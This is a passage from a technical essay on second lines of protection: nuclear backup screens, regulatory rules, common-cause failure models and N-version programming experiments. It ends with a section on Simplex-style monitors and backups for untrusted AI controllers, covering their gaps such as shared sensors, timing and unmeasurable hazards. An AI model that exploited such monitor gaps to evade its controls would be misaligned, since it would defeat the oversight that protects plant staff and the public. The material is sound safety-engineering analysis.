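Zhan and Zhang began by removing the backup from the model and calculating the core damage frequency for 26 events. They selected the six that each contributed more than one core-damage accident in ten million reactor-years, or 1 per cent of the design requirement for the whole plant. They then followed each accident sequence to see which equipment the backup would need to start and what measurement could trigger it. Finally, they put the backup into the model and ran it again.

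The table gives results for the six selected events and two that missed the screen. At this scale, the screening value is 100.

| Event | Expected frequency per year | Core damage per billion reactor-years, no backup | With backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient with feedwater available | 1.4 | 1,920 | 3.6 |
| Loss of feedwater | 0.34 | 479 | 0.9 |
| Loss of feedwater to one steam generator | 0.19 | 264 | 0.6 |
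| Loss of offsite power | 0.12 | 216 | 1.4 |
| Loss of component cooling or service water | 0.14 | 197 | 0.4 |
| Loss of condenser | 0.11 | 189 | 1.0 |
| Safety injection line break (not selected) | 0.0002 | 99.9 | 93.3 |
| Large loss of coolant (not selected) | 0.000005 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| All 26 events | | 3,789 | 233 |

The totals are sums of the individual results. Without the backup, the six selected events account for 86 per cent of the risk. The complete backup reduces the total risk by a factor of about 16.

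For general transients, the reduction is more than 500-fold. To get this result, Zhan and Zhang must assume that when the main systems fail and the plant needs the backup, the backup also fails no more than about one time in 500. They justify this by the differences in technology between the backup and the main systems, but they do not give the failure probabilities behind their results. If a shared cause could disable both more often than this, the benefit would be smaller.

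The selected functions, which the backup performs automatically, include tripping the reactor and turbine, removing heat by natural circulation, injecting borated water, and isolating and cooling the containment. Zhan and Zhang left other functions to the operator, including opening the valves that depressurize the cooling circuit. Opening those valves by mistake would cause a loss of coolant, and a total loss of other cooling was too rare to justify that risk.

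They found their list basically consistent with an existing AP1000 design. The main difference was an extra signal, high containment pressure, to start isolation and cooling. The agreement is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because they had the existing design available for comparison.

The risk screen and the British threshold can select different accidents for backup. A safety valve sticking open on a main steam line is estimated to occur about once in 420 years, so British inspectors would look for a second line of protection. The risk screen excluded this event because, without the backup, it contributed only 33 core-damage accidents per billion reactor-years. The backup designed for other events also reduces that figure to less than one.

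The screen also depends on how analysts divide the events. The safety injection line break missed the screening value by 0.1 per cent. The model has separate entries for large, medium and small losses of coolant, and for breaks in two injection lines. None passed, but together they contribute 204 core-damage accidents per billion reactor-years, twice the screening value. Separating them may make engineering sense, since large and small breaks need different equipment, but a designer could also keep a whole type of accident below the screening value by splitting it into enough entries.

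With the backup installed, those five pipe breaks account for 73 per cent of the remaining risk. About one large loss of coolant in 110 would still damage the core, compared with one general transient in 400 million. The total risk is still low because large breaks are rare. The study covers only internal faults while the reactor is at power, so including earthquakes or fires could change the ranking.

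### One set of rods in the BWRX-300

It can be hard to say what counts as a backup, as the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, shows. According to the NRC, its control rod drives use two diverse forces to move the rods. The drives position the rods in fine steps during normal operation, and the plant has several ways to insert them rapidly.

Having two ways to drive the rods protects against a failed drive mechanism, but both need the same rods to move freely, as does alternate rod injection in American plants. GE Vernova also lists a boron injection system among the BWRX-300's engineered safety features, which is a more convincing second means of shutdown if the rods jam.

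Slow boron injection may be enough under the current Canadian rule if the core's own physics would keep the reactor within its limits after a fast shutdown failed. If it would not, a regulator would have to decide whether another way of driving the same rods is separate and independent enough to count as the second fast means of shutdown.

The British reviews have not found a reason to reject the design. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) summarizes the second step of its assessment, which reviews a design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. ONR's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Assessment Report Fuel and Core Design* found no fundamental safety shortfall that could prevent ONR from permitting construction, but it identified areas that need more evidence. ONR's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Assessment Report Probabilistic Safety Analysis* reached the same conclusion,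 provided that suitable evidence follows at a later stage. These are early judgements on the generic design, and a future safety case will still have to prove the details.

### Can a plant have too little protection against rare accidents?

Limiting a backup's scope lets the designer keep it simple and leave out equipment that could start by mistake. ONR limits conservative design basis analysis to a range of frequencies partly to avoid placing unduly onerous demands on construction and operation.

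The obvious weakness of a limit based on frequency is that the frequency has to be estimated. ONR no longer expects design basis analysis for events rarer than once in 100,000 years, and it acknowledges that estimates near that threshold are likely to be very uncertain or have little data behind them.

Like the CNSC, ONR restricts how operators calculate the frequency of a fault. They have to add the frequencies of all its causes, including those of milder versions that need the same protection. Suppose a cooling fault has four causes, each expected once in 2,000 years. Each would be infrequent by itself, but together they produce the fault once in 500 years, so it needs two lines of protection. Operators may count versions of a fault separately only if they need different protection. Inspectors are also supposed to challenge a low estimate that relies on favourable conditions the operator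 cannot check or control.

These rules would have required the analysts to defend the AP1000 screen. They might not have changed it, since the analysts had reason to separate some breaks.

ONR also makes analysts include any failures that the fault causes, such as a burst pipe flooding the pumps meant to deal with it. They must assume the worst permitted maintenance state and a single random failure in the main protection. So an infrequent fault may have only one line of protection, but that line has to work under all these conditions.

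A strong single line of protection is still vulnerable to common-cause failure. ONR therefore requires operators to consider accidents beyond the design basis and add reasonably practicable measures against them too. For new reactors, it expects operators to analyse certain multiple failures explicitly and to study severe accidents in which the core melts. Analysts can use more realistic assumptions for these cases, and the equipment can be of lower quality.

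A few failures have no practical backup. If the reactor pressure vessel breaks apart, for instance, no available equipment may be able to control the consequences. ONR lets the operator exclude such a failure by making a specific argument that it will not happen, but the vessel's design and the supporting evidence must meet demanding requirements.

The ONR draft of 2026 would go further for accidents with severe consequences. Operators would have to show that sequences leading to a large or early release are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". Under the draft, design basis analysis of high-consequence faults should also include common-cause failures if the initiating fault is within the design basis or the whole sequence is above the usual cut-off. Read literally, this "or" would require operators to analyse a common-cause failure even for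 a fault expected once in 50,000 years, although with more realistic assumptions. That would considerably weaken the threshold of once in 1,000 years. ONR may not intend to go that far, since elsewhere the draft keeps the cut-off of once in ten million years and allows for judgement.

The cut-off is hard to justify for the worst accidents. The draft sets a basic safety level of once in 100,000 years for the total risk of accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, and a more demanding level of once in ten million years. A single sequence leading to such an accident, with a frequency just below the cut-off, would account for nearly all of the risk allowed at the more demanding level. A plant can have many such sequences, so the frequency rule also needs a probabilistic analysis of the whole plant that adds them up.

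For shutdown, the draft calls for at least two diverse and independent systems in every civil reactor, each able to shut the reactor down in time by itself. Only one has to be able to keep the reactor subcritical in the most reactive conditions. The principle has no exception for rare faults, which puts it closer to Canada's 1977 policy than to the American rule.

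## How much reliability can a second system add?

The British draft requires two shutdown systems, but that requirement alone does not determine how rarely both will fail. Analysts describe each system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million.

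Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities gives the right result only if the backup covers every demand that the primary system covers and their failures are statistically independent. Small departures from either condition change the result greatly.

Software that fails under certain conditions will fail every time it meets them. Its failures can still be given a probability because nobody knows what conditions the next demand will bring, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. If a fault causes a failure only at a combination of pressure and temperature that occurs in one demand in 1,000, the probability of failure on demand is one in 1,000. The same program would have a different probability in a plant with a different mix of demands.

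Tests can support modest claims of reliability. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* realistic tests, which drops to 1 per cent at about 4,600 tests. So 4,600 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 46,000 tests. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A later study found that one in 1,000 would still keep the risk tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure.

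By the same formula, supporting a claim that a pair of systems has a one-in-a-million failure probability takes 4.6 million tests, so the joint figure usually rests on an argument about how the two systems are related. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently at very high reliability. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak.

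### Demands the backup does not cover

Suppose a primary system and its backup fail independently, each 1,000 times per million demands. If the backup covers every demand, both fail on the same demand about once per million. But if 5 per cent of demands are outside the backup's scope, only the primary system can respond to those 50,000 per million, and it fails in 50 of them. Both systems fail in about one of the remaining 950,000. The total is about 51 failures per million, roughly fifty times the rate found by multiplying the two systems' failure rates.

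In general, if *u* is the uncovered share of demands, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure probabilities of the primary and the backup, the pair fails with probability

*u* *p*₁ + (1 − *u*) *p*₁ *p*₂.

Improving the backup reduces only the last term. Even a backup that never failed would leave 50 failures per million. Bringing the pair down to 10 failures per million, or one in 100,000, requires an uncovered share below about 0.9 per cent.

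A partial-scope backup can still meet that condition, because rare accidents make up a tiny share of demands. The American task force assumed 4.3 serious transients a year for boiling water reactors. At that rate, a pipe break expected once in 1,000 years accounts for about 0.02 per cent of demands, and leaving it out of the backup's scope adds only 0.23 failures per million demands.

But if the pipe break damaged the primary system so badly that it failed one time in ten, the gap would add 23 failures per million, more than twice the goal of 10. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although a failed shutdown after a pipe break could release far more radioactive material than one after a mild transient.

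### Failures with a shared cause

A backup may cover every demand and still fail from the same cause as the primary system. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which divides each system's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable both systems. The Greek letter β stands for the shared portion. If each system has failure probability *p*, the pair fails with probability

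β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β at 5 per cent and *p* at 1,000 per million, the pair again fails about 51 times per million. Shared causes add almost exactly as many failures as the gap in scope because each makes the backup useless in one out of every 20 of the primary's failures. The effects add up, so a pair with both problems would fail about 98 times per million.

Shared causes reduce the benefit of improving both systems. If the systems fail independently, halving each one's failure probability cuts the probability of joint failure to a quarter. With a β of 5 per cent, the same improvement only about halves it, because nearly all the remaining joint failures come from shared causes.

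Analysts commonly use values of β from a few per cent to about 10 per cent for redundant equipment of one type. Diverse systems should have lower values, but they fail together so rarely that there is little data on how much lower. The model also uses the same β for every demand, although some demands may be much more likely than others to defeat both systems.

### Why separately built systems fail together

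In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that a single number could describe this. Their model considers all the programs that different people might write to the same specification. For each possible demand *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which Littlewood and colleagues call the demand's difficulty.

Suppose a buyer picks two of the programs at random. On any given demand they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². But the buyer does not know which demand will come, and has to average over all of them:

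average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the naive product. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between demands, is never negative. The probability that two separately written programs fail together is therefore at least as high as the naive product. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two are equal only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult.

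One system's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes it more likely that the other system failed too. Suppose 90 per cent of demands are easy and each system fails on 100 per million of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and each system fails on 9,100 per million. Each system averages 1,000 failures per million demands, but 91 per cent of those failures happen on hard demands, where the other system is also more likely to fail. Even without a flood, shared component or copied code, both systems fail together on 8.3 per million demands, about eight times the 1 per million expected if their failures were independent.

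Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same pool. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller allow the teams to use different methods, so a demand can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The probability of joint failure is then

(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The invented example below compares two possible backups for system A, in failures per million demands. A is less reliable in small leaks because they barely change the pressure that triggers it.

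| Type of demand | Share of demands | System A | Backup with the same weakness | Backup with a different weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leaks | 10% | 9,100 | 9,100 | 100 |
| Fast power rises | 10% | 100 | 100 | 9,100 |
| All others | 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fails together with A | | | 8.3 | 0.19 |

All three systems have the same average failure rate, but the choice of backup changes the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 40. With the second backup, both systems fail together about one-fifth as often as they would if their failures were independent.

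That result requires the two systems' weaknesses to be almost completely separate. In this example, the covariance is negative only if fewer than one in ten of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for its backup. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify a claim of negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller did find negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but measuring it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, while an owner with two systems has only one of each.

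The model still gives a reason to insist on different methods, because two different methods should, other things being equal, produce a pair at least as good as two programs made by the same method. But a backup made by a different method may be less reliable. If a backup failed 10,000 times per million on every type of demand, its failures would be independent of system A's, and the pair would fail 10 times per million. Pairing A with the backup that shares its weakness gives a slightly lower rate, 8.3 per million, because that backup is more reliable overall.

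Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the same analysis to hardware whose chance of failing varies with its surroundings. Two quite different devices may both be more likely to fail in hot steam, for example. In a CANDU reactor, a burst fuel channel probably makes both the shutdown rods and the liquid poison system more likely to fail, since it could damage either.

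### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

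Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a trusted program. They estimated that this represented about 20 years of use. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average across all the programs was about 700 failures.

But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, we would expect about 127 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

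The published counts also show how much the dependence varied between pairs. For four pairs, each with one program from each university, this table compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the two programs failed independently.

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
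| 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 would have been a worthless backup for program 8, because it failed in every case where program 8 failed. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other. The owner of a particular pair can't learn from an average over all the programs which of these situations applies.

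About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. They had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. In a real project, errors in a shared specification could add to the joint failures.

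The redundancy still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson also calculated that combinations of three programs, with the majority deciding the output, would fail on average about 40 times per million, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about one failure per million. According to Littlewood and colleagues, some three-program combinations were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

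### What the critics said

The critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of this way of writing software, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students' programming had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

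In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method in UCLA's earlier papers. The students had already tested their programs before the 200 tests, which served only to screen the programs. These programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson granted that one comparison might be unfair because the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately difficult.

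Their most important answer was that counting identical faults does not measure joint failure, since some of their programs had failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and included detailed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

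NASA then led a larger experiment, which had Kelly on the team and used a development method close to UCLA's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* covers 20 programs from four universities, tested on 921,000 inputs. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On average, a single program failed on 6,000 inputs per million, and a combination of three failed on 200 per million.

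The reply is convincing on independence but less conclusive about how large the effect would be in industry. Knight and Leveson limited their result to the one application they tested, and their programs were only a few hundred lines long. They thought professionals might produce different results, but not necessarily fewer joint failures.

Littlewood and colleagues describe one experiment that did use industrial programmers. A second version of the program masked about 70 per cent of the main version's failures. The remaining 30 per cent is far more than the 5 per cent assumed earlier to be shared, although the checks that decided when to switch versions may have caused some of it. Most such experiments have been small because they are expensive. That may change now that language models can write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports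 that people have started to try this approach.

A second system can also improve the reliability an owner can claim by more than it improves the average. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a single system fails 1,000 times per million on average. Because some systems turn out much worse, its owner can claim with 99 per cent confidence only that it fails no more than 10,000 times per million. Adding a diverse system mainly protects the owner against having built an unusually bad first one. It halves the average to 500 but lowers the 99 per cent limit tenfold, to 1,000.

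### A backup that may have no faults

Multiplying probabilities is safe in one arrangement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a pair in which channel A is an ordinary, complicated system that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain none. The useful number for B is then the probability that it contains a fault.

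The pair can fail only if B is imperfect, and at worst an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. The pair's probability of failure is therefore no higher than A's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on 1,000 demands per million and there is a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault, the pair's probability of failure is at most 10 per million demands.

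This avoids the problem of hard demands, because whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. There is also no need to know how often the two channels fail together, because the bound already assumes the worst case. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but would almost never fail because of them.

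The 1 per cent is harder to justify. Testing alone cannot show that a channel is perfect unless the tests cover everything, an approach the NRC accepts for very simple devices. Otherwise the figure is a judgement about the design and the analysis behind it. The figure also covers only design faults. Parts of a perfectly designed channel can still wear out, so the safety case has to include those failures separately.

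The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also have a common source. Suppose the 1 per cent doubt about B comes entirely from the chance that a specification it shares with A is wrong. If the specification is right, A fails once in 2,000 demands, and if it is wrong, once in 20. A still averages about 1,000 failures per million demands, so multiplying by 1 per cent again gives about 10 per million. But B is imperfect only when the specification is wrong, and A then fails 50,000 times per million demands. The correct bound is 1 per cent of that, or 500 per million.

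A backup's scope also affects how much reliability it adds. A backup is often simple because it handles only a few kinds of accident. It does nothing on other demands, so even a flawless design is not a perfect channel for them. If 5 per cent of demands are outside B's scope, and A fails on those as often as on the rest, those demands alone add 50 failures per million demands. A designer might then do better with a somewhat more complicated backup that covers more kinds of accident.

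### How rules limit the credit

Some safety cases avoid these difficulties by giving diversity no numerical credit. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 use diverse flight control software, but their certification did not rely on this diversity. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

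American nuclear guidance also mostly avoids putting a number on how much reliability a second system adds. Even the scoring method in NUREG/CR-7007, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, compares designs without giving a probability that two systems fail together.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that an operator can claim for a system with redundant or diverse parts. It generally does not accept a claim that common causes will disable such a system less than once in 100,000 demands, and the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 if the system is complex or novel. Suppose a simple system has two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but the operator can claim no better than one in 100,000. Adding a third channel of the same kind would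 not change that. To claim a lower failure rate, the operator needs another protective system and must make the case that it is independent of the first.

Canada's figure of one failure in 100,000 demands for shutdown as a whole is a design target, so strictly speaking it does not cap what an owner may claim. Two shutdown systems that each just met the old limit of 0.001 years of unavailability per year would both be unavailable for a millionth of the time if they failed independently. The target is ten times looser, but by the beta-factor formula, the two systems would meet it only if they shared less than about 0.9 per cent of their failures.

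The CNSC also requires that all accident sequences together cause significant core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. This limit uses the same number but applies per year of reactor operation, not per demand. Suppose a reactor needs its shutdown function four times a year in events that would damage the core if shutdown failed. At exactly one failure in 100,000 demands, these events alone would cause core damage at four times the limit. The reactor's owner would have to reduce the number of such events, make shutdown more reliable or show that the core could survive some of the failures.

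The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, credits each protection layer separately. The guidance accompanying IEC 61511, the industry's international standard for automatic safety systems, describes one method, called layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes a single accident scenario, estimates how often its cause occurs and multiplies by the failure probability of each independent protection layer. For example, suppose a plant loses cooling once in ten years, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic trip fails one time in 100. The accident then happens once in 10,000 years.

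A layer earns this credit only if it passes several tests:

- It must be able to prevent the accident in question by itself.
- It must be independent of the event that started the scenario and of every other layer that gets credit.
- It must be dependable enough to reduce the risk at least tenfold.
- The owner must be able to check it, through testing and records.

If cooling fails because a temperature sensor gives a false reading, an alarm that uses the same sensor gets no credit in that scenario, although it may get full credit in another. Because the analyst considers each scenario separately, accidents that the backup does not cover cannot be hidden in an average.

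IEC 61511 also limits credit for the ordinary control system. Unless that system meets the standard's own requirements for safety systems, an analyst can credit a protection layer within it with reducing risk at most tenfold. The analyst may count only one such layer if the control system caused the event, and no more than two otherwise. When a plant needs its automatic systems to reduce risk more than 10,000-fold, the 2016 edition tells the owner to reconsider the design and look for ways to depend on them less.

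The weakness of this method is that it gives a layer either full credit or none, depending on whether it passes the independence test. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that layers with no shared equipment may still be partly dependent. But the error from treating them as independent is limited because the method claims only modest reliability for each layer. In the cooling example, the alarm and the trip fail together once in 1,000 demands if they are independent. If 5 per cent of the trip's failures also disabled the alarm, this would rise to about 1.5 in 1,000. The same 5 per cent made joint failure about fifty times as likely for the pair of highly reliable systems, so the strict limits on claiming very low failure probabilities seem justified.

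### Why a reliable pair can still fail the accident analysis

These limits concern how often both systems fail, while the rule that credits the less effective system concerns the result when only one works. In the invented accident C, system 2 alone gives a result 1.3 times the permitted limit. The rule uses that result even if the owner can prove that the two systems fail together only once in a billion demands. Another plant might have results far below the limit with either system, but also have a shared fault that disables both once in 10,000 demands. That plant would pass the accident analysis but miss the Canadian reliability target.

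The definition of failure connects the two questions. If any result above the limit counts as a failure, system 2 fails in accident C even when every part of it works, so accident C is effectively outside its scope. Suppose accident C makes up 5 per cent of demands and the systems are otherwise independent, each failing 1,000 times per million demands. The pair fails about 51 times per million. If the regulator applies a looser limit when a shutdown system has failed, as the CNSC can, system 2's result in accident C may become acceptable. If it does, the estimate drops to one failure per million without any change to the plant.

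## What backup is expected when an AI component controls a machine or plant?

Engineers can credit a shutdown system with a low failure rate because they can test it and analyse its design. But no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a larger system, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The regulators also thought that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems, because these systems have too many internal states.

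One way around this is to let the AI run the machine while simpler equipment stands ready to take over. The safety case then depends mainly on the simpler equipment. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) study how to combine trusted and untrusted parts so that the whole system can be considered safe. The Simplex architecture, a well-known solution from 1994, was originally a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

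### How the Simplex architecture works

The architecture has a capable controller that nobody trusts, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. In its basic form, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The AI and the backup each calculate a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the machine back to safety from its current state.
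4. If so, the switch sends the AI's command to the motors. If the machine is about to leave the range from which the backup can recover, the switch sends the backup's command instead.
5. The backup stays in control until the machine is well inside the safe range, and then the AI resumes.

The monitor doesn't have to evaluate whether the AI's command is good, so it is much easier to design than a program that checks the AI's reasoning. This resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complicated channel with a very simple one, except that here the monitor also has to determine when to switch.

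The arrangement works only if the monitor detects danger in time and the backup can recover from every state in which the switch may happen. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after an obstacle comes within the trigger distance. At speed *v*, it needs 0.2*v* + *v*²/4 metres to stop. That is 0.45 metres at 1 metre per second, 1.4 metres at 2 and 2.85 metres at 3. A monitor that triggers half a metre from an obstacle therefore protects the vehicle only at the lowest of these speeds. The scope of the backup depends on what the AI can make the machine do.

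The monitor, backup and switch must also keep working when the AI fails. Separate programs can still fail together if they rely on the same faulty information. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which draws on work by the safety consultancy Adelard, gives an example with five sensors, each correct 90 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, a majority vote is correct 99.1 per cent of the time. But an object missing from the training data could make all five wrong at once.

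Taking repeated measurements with one sensor may not help much either. The report cites a program for tracking people in video that missed about 24 per cent of them in individual images and missed 22 per cent of them for most of a sequence. If each image gave an independent chance of detection, the program would eventually have picked up nearly everyone.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the architecture on two machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod upright. They trained a small neural network in simulation to do this and used a standard linear controller as the backup.

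The pendulum's state consists of two angles and two angular speeds, written together as *x*. Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which the backup could recover as an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional equivalent of an oval:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1.

The matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape and was chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the estimated region of recovery. The left side of the formula is an index of instability, which is 0 when the rod is upright and still. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the AI when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

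A bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery before the next check. The monitor could rule this out only by predicting the next state instead of checking the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time and because the ellipsoid was considerably smaller than the true region of recovery. They sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the backup would fail, though they acknowledge that sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

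Timing was also tight, as the AI had 4 milliseconds to return each command and the slowest of 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds. At one cycle every 4 milliseconds, 10,000 cycles take only 40 seconds, so slower responses could well occur in longer use. To allow for this, the monitor also checks that the AI has delivered a fresh command.

The other machine was a wheeled rover driving along a corridor about 20 metres long. It measured distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner, ten times a second. As obstacles came closer, the backup limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. A human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the AI could drive again.

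| Fault or disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Push on the pendulum | The AI moved the rod towards instability, the backup steadied it, and the AI resumed |
| Command to drive the rover at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second | The backup slowed the rover and stopped it in time |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The backup triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack that doubled the AI's speed commands | The rover finished the course, with the backup limiting its speed near the walls |

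These demonstrations are encouraging, but they don't show how often the protection would fail. The attack was also mild, because it only multiplied the AI's output through a channel the experimenters had built for the purpose.

The two controllers were only partly independent. They ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, software that divides a computer's hardware between programs. A flaw in the chip or hypervisor could disable both. (Three of the team are affiliated with the company that makes the hypervisor.) On the rover, the AI and the monitor also used the same LiDAR. If it overstated the distance to an obstacle, both would be wrong. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults, but did not test one.

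The rover's side protection also had a weakness. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so large safety zones would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller, reasoning that the AI never commanded more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack raised that limit to 2 metres per second. The rover still reached the end, but it weaved between the walls, probably because the AI had never driven that fast in training. The side protection had therefore relied partly on a speed limit inside the component that the architecture treats as untrustworthy. A limit enforced by the backup would be easier to defend.

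### Which accidents does the backup have to cover?

A nuclear reactor already resembles the Simplex architecture, because its trip system backs up its control system. If an operator puts AI in the control system and leaves the trip system unchanged, the plant may seem to have the backup it needs.

But engineers designed the trip system for a list of initiating events, including malfunctions of the old control system. Suppose the plant had separate controllers for the rods and the feedwater, and one AI replaces both. The AI could withdraw rods while cutting the feedwater. The existing safety case may treat these as two events, each analysed with the other system behaving normally. If one AI can cause both, the analyst has to treat the combination as a single initiating event.

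Conventional equipment can sometimes keep the existing list of analysed accidents valid by limiting the AI's inputs and outputs, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest. For instance, if fixed hardware stops the control rods from moving faster than they could before, the AI cannot cause a faster withdrawal than the one already analysed. The limits also need to cover combinations of commands, since commands that are acceptable alone may be unsafe together.

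AI can also make familiar accidents more common by giving bad advice, without controlling the reactor. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses the turbine's maintenance records and recommends too little maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and places more demands on its safety systems.

The backup that the rules require can depend on how often a fault is expected to occur. If an AI system made the same fault occur once in 500 years instead of once in 2,000, the British guidance would normally call for a second line of protection.

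In the United States, replacing a plant's ordinary control system with AI could reopen an analysis of its protection system. An applicant may credit the ordinary control system in an accident where the protection software fails, as Areva did for the US EPR. If AI ran the control system, the applicant would have to show that the AI would help in such an accident, which is difficult without a way to estimate its reliability.

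### Hazards that a monitor cannot measure

Monitors work best when engineers can express safety as limits on things they can measure. If AI is flying an aircraft, for example, a monitor can compare the airspeed, bank angle and height above the ground with fixed limits, and a simple controller can take over before the aircraft stalls or hits a hill.

Now suppose the AI misunderstands an instruction from air traffic control and lines up with the wrong one of two parallel runways. The speed, angle and height may all be normal. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to know which runway the controller meant. Engineers could give it that information through a separate data link, but they would have to foresee the problem and build the link.

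The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on AI guardrails, suggests that the common idea of a guardrail may be too simple. It proposes drawing on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The aircraft example supports this, because a limit on airspeed may work very well against stalls but do nothing to keep the aircraft off the wrong runway. A safety case therefore has to list the hazards each limit covers. Otherwise, a good result for stalls could make the backup look more complete than it is.

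The same limitation applies to the AI's surroundings. Nesti and colleagues could calculate an ellipsoid for the pendulum because they had equations for how it moves. For the rover, they had to set the distances by experiment, partly because its wheels slipped on the corridor floor. A monitor for a car in traffic would also have to allow for what other drivers might do, and its designers could not list every situation. They could make the monitor more cautious, but the car would then stop unnecessarily more often.

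### What regulators and standards ask for

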